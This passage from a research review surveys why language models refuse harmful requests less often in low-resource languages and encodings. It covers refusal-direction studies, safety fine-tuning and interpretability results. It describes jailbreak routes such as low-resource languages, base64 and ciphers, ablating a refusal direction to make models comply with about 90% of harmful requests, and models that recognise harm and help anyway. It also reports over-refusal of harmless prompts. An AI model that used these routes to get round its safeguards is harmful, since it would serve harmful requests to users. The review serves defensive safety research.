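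The result for translated prompts with English reasoning suggests that a model can learn to respond to a request in Thai by reasoning about safety in English, even if it would normally reason in Thai. The model trained on translated reasoning often did better in English too, so some of the improvement may have come from more varied training data. The write-up reports no test on harmless requests.

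### Copying o1-mini's refusals

An approach that takes fewer resources is to train models on refusals from a safer reasoning model. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues collected o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 multilingual prompts and trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B to imitate those responses.

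All three models gave more unsafe answers on MultiJail, with increases of up to 16.6 percentage points. Much of the increase came from training data containing what the researchers call "boundary" refusals, which were more nuanced than a plain no. Removing these refusals reduced the increase and in some cases reversed it, although the models still got worse at mathematics.

The smaller models learned from o1-mini's answers without seeing its reasoning. A nuanced reply may depend on a judgment about what the user wants, and a model that copies only the wording could learn to be partly helpful without learning when to stop helping. That would fit OpenAI's argument for training on reasoning as well as answers. But the experiment didn't include a model trained on the reasoning, so it can't confirm this explanation.

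### Making the answer follow the reasoning

The gap between reasoning and answer seems easier to repair than a lack of understanding. In the *ACTR* study, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B by rewarding them whenever the answer agreed with the safety judgment in the chain of thought, whether or not the answer was safe. The training used prompts in six languages, including Chinese and Nepali, and changed only a small set of parameters that seemed important for using the reasoning.

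The improvement carried over to languages outside the training data. In Swahili, the share of unsafe answers fell from 62.9% to 1.3% for Qwen and from 8.3% to 3.5% for Gemma. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, which used a different method and only four training languages, also reports good transfer to low-resource languages left out of its training.

The choice of parameters affected how often Qwen refused harmless questions. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen the same training but changed randomly chosen parameters, it became almost as safe on MultiJail as it did with the selected ones, but it refused 52% of the harmless questions on XSTest, up from 4.4%. With the selected parameters, it refused 6.4%, and its accuracy on mathematics problems in Thai rose from 85.2% to 90.0%, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything in Thai.

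Rewarding agreement with the models' reasoning made them much safer, which suggests that the reasoning usually read the requests correctly. Reasoning in English therefore probably does work as a translation step in languages that a model reads fairly well, at least for recognizing harm. It restores refusal less reliably when the model has to answer in a language in which it has seen few refusals. The direct evidence for this problem comes from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may have less trouble.

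A model that barely understands a language may have no accurate translation to reason about. None of these experiments compared thinking on and off in Twi or Amharic while also checking what the model understood. Larger datasets would make such tests easier. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) provides more than a million safety prompts in 44 languages and keeps every prompt derived from a test example out of the training data. Otherwise, a model could do well on a test prompt in one language because it had trained on the same prompt in another.

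## What happens inside models when a harmful request is not in English

When a model answers a harmful question in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and still failed to refuse. These two failures are hard to distinguish from the model's answers alone, so since 2025 several groups have examined the activity inside open models.

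If a model fails to recognize the harm in a Swahili request, restating the request in English while reasoning should help, because models usually recognize harm best in English. If the model has already recognized the harm, the restatement will help only if it triggers a refusal. It may not, since the self-jailbreaking models often described a request as harmful and then helped anyway.

A model may also fail to understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* checked whether models could recover the goal of each harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals in English, but 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Larger models recovered 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages. The smaller models gave harmful answers to the requests they understood about as often as in English (71.0%, compared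 with 67.9%), but less often to those they didn't understand (53.7%, compared with 63.8%).

Most studies of internal activity use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a size at which misunderstanding is common. When these models seem not to recognize that a request is harmful, they may simply not have understood the language.

### Reading a concept from a model's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these numbers at the end of a prompt, just before the model starts its reply.

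To compute a refusal direction, they record the activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful prompts − average activity on harmless prompts

Suppose activations were two numbers instead of thousands. If harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), so only the first number matters. A new prompt with activations (4, 3) would score 4 along this direction, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1.

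A high score shows only that the activity resembles the activity on harmful prompts. To test whether the direction affects refusal, researchers change the activity while the model runs. Removing the direction deletes the part of the activity that lies along it, so (4, 3) becomes (0, 3). Adding the direction increases that part, so (4, 3) might become (6, 3). If the model refuses less after the removal and more after the addition, the direction is at least part of the cause of refusal.

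The subtraction picks up any difference between the two sets of prompts, not just harm. In the matched prompts Zhang and colleagues used to study look-alike letters, the harmful ones were slightly longer (86 characters on average, compared with 74). Given one prompt of each kind, a program that used only length would pick the harmful one about 65% of the time.

Researchers also use different names for the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Some call it a refusal direction, and others call it a harmfulness direction. Other studies compute a refusal direction by comparing requests that the model refused with requests that it answered, which can give a quite different result. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers, so a prompt could activate one without the other.

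### Is the refusal direction universal?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed each refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and tested models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families on 572 harmful prompts per language.

Removing the refusal direction computed from English made models comply with many more harmful requests in all 14 languages. The researchers then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai and removed each one from three models. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% in the other languages too. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel, so each model seems to use one refusal mechanism across languages.

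A refusal mechanism shared across languages makes it harder to explain why the models refuse less often in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts overlaps more outside English, which weakens the signal for refusal. They measured the overlap with a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are clearly separate and close to 0 when they overlap. The next table compares these scores with the share of harmful requests that each unmodified model answered.

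| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: answered | Llama: separation | Qwen2.5 7B: answered | Qwen: separation | Gemma 2 9B: answered | Gemma: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

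All three models separate harmful from harmless prompts best in English, as the explanation predicts. But Llama and Qwen separate them better in Yoruba than in German, Chinese or Thai, even though Yoruba has by far the most harmful compliance. Only Gemma fits the expected pattern.

In October 2026, Ivanova pointed out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study, and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Before any change, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

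Adding the English direction lowered compliance in all of these languages, to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So the model could refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, even though it rarely did so without it. These rates cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless requests the model would also have refused.

Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik worked less well. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only from 4.9% to 5.9%. Ivanova concludes that languages in which the model rarely refuses don't yield a direction that reliably affects refusal in any language. That seems right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian.

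The retest narrows the 2025 claim without contradicting it, because Wang and colleagues claimed universality only for directions from languages in which models already refuse reliably. If a model almost never refuses in Bashkir, its activity on harmful Bashkir prompts will contain little that leads to refusal, so averaging that activity can't recover a refusal direction. Ivanova's results come from one model. She is not a native speaker of the three languages and checked the translations through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

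### Evidence that models recognize the harm

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, June 2026) makes the strongest case that models represent harmful requests as harmful internally but fail to refuse them. It extended the 2025 dataset to 23 languages, including six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Across Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones.

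The researchers computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. This was true even in some languages where the models refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses any prompt that scores above 10. Harmful prompts in English might average 14 and harmless ones 2, while in Amharic they might average 7 and 1. The two groups would still be easy to tell apart in Amharic, but most of the harmful prompts would score too low to trigger refusal.

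If this is what happens, raising the scores should restore refusal. Adding the direction did increase refusal in low-resource languages, and these languages needed a larger addition to reach their highest refusal rates. But adding it to every prompt would also make a model refuse harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to label each prompt as harmful or harmless based on the model's activations. They added the direction for prompts labeled harmful and removed it for the rest.

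The classifier used data from high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table shows average refusal rates in the six low-resource languages. The last column gives the share of remaining failures in which the classifier flagged the request as harmful but adding the direction still didn't produce a refusal.

| Model | Harmful requests refused: before | After | Harmless requests refused: before | After | Remaining failures despite correct label |
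|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 50.3% |

Refusal of harmful requests rose much more than refusal of harmless ones, so the models' activity must contain information that distinguishes the two. The examples in the target language were especially important for Llama. The method widened the gap between Llama's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 to 41.5 percentage points with these examples, but narrowed it to 19.0 points without them.

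The method also worked on harmful requests in Indonesian, Javanese and other regional languages. Refusal rates rose from 6.0% to 68.1% for Qwen and from 14.9% to 88.7% for Gemma. Native speakers had written or edited many of these requests, so the main result is less likely to depend on quirks of machine translation.

Still, the paper's title overstates what the experiments show. A classifier can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use, and that information may be cruder than recognition of harm. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so a word like "bomb" in the prompt's language might be enough to identify many of the harmful ones. A model could register such a word without understanding what the user wants. Aziz and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of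 the failures.

Their results for Amharic suggest that Qwen had a more basic problem. It refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals didn't track harm. The classifier labeled 83.6% of the harmful requests correctly, but Qwen still didn't refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests after the researchers added the direction. The study counted only whether a model refused, so some of these replies may have been nonsense instead of harmful answers.

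### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

In August 2026, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reached a more pessimistic conclusion from four African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also rewrote them with local references and phrasing. The researchers then compared the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language with the same difference in English. Their main measure is the share of the English refusal direction that the other language retains:

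share retained = (English direction · other language's direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A language with the same direction as English would score 100%, and one with an unrelated direction would score 0%. A negative score means harmful prompts are, on average, lower along the English direction than harmless ones. The table gives the results for the literal translations.

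| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. The versions with local phrasing scored similarly, from −7.7% to 6.6%, except for Swahili in Llama at 27.7%. Cultural differences in how people express harm therefore don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores.

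The exception for Swahili matches the results of the study by Aziz and colleagues, in which Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic. The native speakers who reviewed the African-language replies also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili.

The researchers infer that models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. In one example that supports this, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent, relevant Swahili. But a low score on the main measure could mean either that this connection is missing or that the model failed to recognize the harm. Many of the models' other replies were repetitive or in the wrong language, and Qwen's Amharic replies often contained corrupted script. The models had trouble with these languages in general, not only with refusing.

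### Where the findings conflict

A low retained share can be compatible with the finding that harm is still detectable. The retained share compares the gap in scores between harmful and harmless prompts in a given language with the same gap in English. The test by Aziz and colleagues instead compares the gap with how much scores vary within that language. A gap one tenth as large as in English can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones if the scores vary little.

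The negative values are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. In the African-language study, harmful Amharic prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones in both Llama and Qwen. Aziz and colleagues tested models of about the same size from the same families and found that harmful prompts usually scored higher in every language they tested, including Amharic. At least one of these results must depend on the choice of prompts, how the researchers computed the direction, or the layer where they measured it.

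The choice of layer could affect these results a good deal. The African-language results in the table all come from layer 16, while Aziz and colleagues chose, for each model, the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most. Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at roughly layers 35 to 40, well after layer 30, where she had computed the English direction. Measuring every language at the same layer could therefore miss a signal that appears at another layer.

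Aziz and colleagues changed the models' activity and observed the effect on refusal, so their results deserve more weight for Amharic and Swahili. The African-language study measured only correlations, as the paper acknowledges, but it is the only one of these studies with evidence on Twi and Hausa.

Both kinds of failure may occur, depending on how well the model knows the language. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages grouped into four resource levels. It paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version of similar length and structure, which makes it harder for a classifier to rely on topic or length.

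In the three better-resourced groups, which included Hindi and Swahili, classifiers trained on the models' internal activity were good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, even in languages where the models often failed to refuse. The signal was much weaker in the lowest-resourced group, and for Yoruba and Zulu the classifiers did little better than guessing in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models often recognize harm in the middle groups, but too weakly to trigger a refusal, while in the lowest group the recognition itself fails.

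This is the most plausible account of the results overall, although the findings for Yoruba conflict. Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba using a direction from high-resource languages, but they measured it in earlier layers and used harmless prompts on unrelated topics, both of which may have made detection easier. If the results from matched prompts are more accurate, models may detect that a Yoruba request mentions something dangerous but not whether the request itself is harmful.

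### Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model

None of these results come from a model that thinks before answering. Among the studies of non-English refusal, only *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, August 2026) examines such a model. It studies Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and Indian languages, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

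The researchers computed a harm direction from the prompts and a refusal direction from the responses, by comparing the model's activity when it refused with its activity when it complied. In the middle layers, the harm direction was nearly the same in every language, with a similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the signal was stronger in English, with a length of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages. The weaker signal in those languages resembles the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

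The refusal direction was strongest in the late layers and almost unrelated to the harm direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 2025 finding of a universal refusal direction, because Wang and colleagues computed their direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, which is how Kompella and Mahajan computed their harm direction. The two studies therefore largely agree that models share a representation of harm across languages and that changing it affects refusal.

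Kompella and Mahajan then tested how recognition leads to refusal. When they added the harm direction once, its effect faded within about two layers and disappeared before the output. When they added it again for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (margin of error 50% to 78%) and only 4% of harmless requests. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, the model refused about 13% of the harmful requests, so most of the effect came from the harm direction.

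The components involved in the last step also differed between languages. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 specialized parts, called experts. In a middle layer, 5 to 7 of the 10 experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top 10 in each Indian language. In the last layer, only 0 to 2 were. The researchers suggest this could explain why refusal fails in one language and works in another, but they didn't test this directly.

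Sarvam-30B still answered some harmful requests in Indian languages, even though it reasoned almost entirely in English letters and its internal activity reflected the harm. English reasoning was therefore not enough to ensure refusal, which is discouraging for explicit decoding. *ACTR* similarly found that reasoning written for the English prompt barely changed the safety of answers in other languages.

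A more hopeful implication is that recognizing harm can lead to refusal if the recognition stays strong while the model writes. A chain of thought that states the harm clearly and returns to it before the answer might act like adding the harm direction at every token. This is a guess, because Kompella and Mahajan didn't compare chains of thought that restated the request with those that didn't.

The researchers didn't test Sarvam-30B with thinking turned off, so they can't say whether reasoning strengthened the link between recognition and refusal. They repeated part of the work on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. They ran that model without reasoning, so the results couldn't confirm the findings about how refusal develops as the model writes. The Indian languages are also much better resourced than Twi.

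To test directly whether restating a request in English helps a model recognize harm, researchers could measure the harm score twice in the same run, at the end of a Swahili request and again just after the model restates it in English. If the score rises and the model then refuses, the restatement probably helped. If the score was already high before the restatement and the model still complies, better translation won't solve the problem. Researchers could then add the harm direction when the model restates the request, to see whether a stronger signal would make it refuse.

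### Work on encodings and ciphers

There is much less evidence of this kind for encodings. In their study of look-alike letters, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether models register harm in encoded text. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activity on plain-text prompts, then applied it to their activity on prompts in 15 encodings. By a standard statistical test, 14 of the 15 seemed to contain a usable signal.

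The researchers then compared these results with encodings that the models couldn't read, where any apparent signal couldn't come from the decoded meaning. Only two encodings showed a stronger signal than the unreadable ones. The researchers also found that testing a classifier on its own training prompts had inflated a result, and they withdrew their account of what happens inside the models. They leave open whether encoding destroys the information about harm or the models keep it but don't use it.

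The same check would be useful for low-resource languages. A harm signal in Yoruba would be more convincing if it were clearly stronger than the signal in a language the model can't read. Without that comparison, researchers can't rule out that the classifier is responding to length, punctuation or a few borrowed words.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* offers indirect evidence about base64. After the researchers removed parameters that Qwen2.5 14B and 32B use to produce harmful content, the share of base64 responses scored as harmful fell from about a fifth to 2.0% for the smaller model and 3.1% for the larger one. The models therefore seem to use much the same parameters to write harmful answers whether or not the request is encoded. The experiment doesn't show whether the models recognized the requests as harmful, and neither is a reasoning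 model.

Explicit decoding may help more with ciphers than with languages. A model that can read some Swahili can detect harm as it processes the request, before it writes anything. A model that has to decode a cipher letter by letter can't detect the harm until it has written out enough of the message. Its first problem is therefore more likely to be failing to detect the harm, which restating the request can fix.
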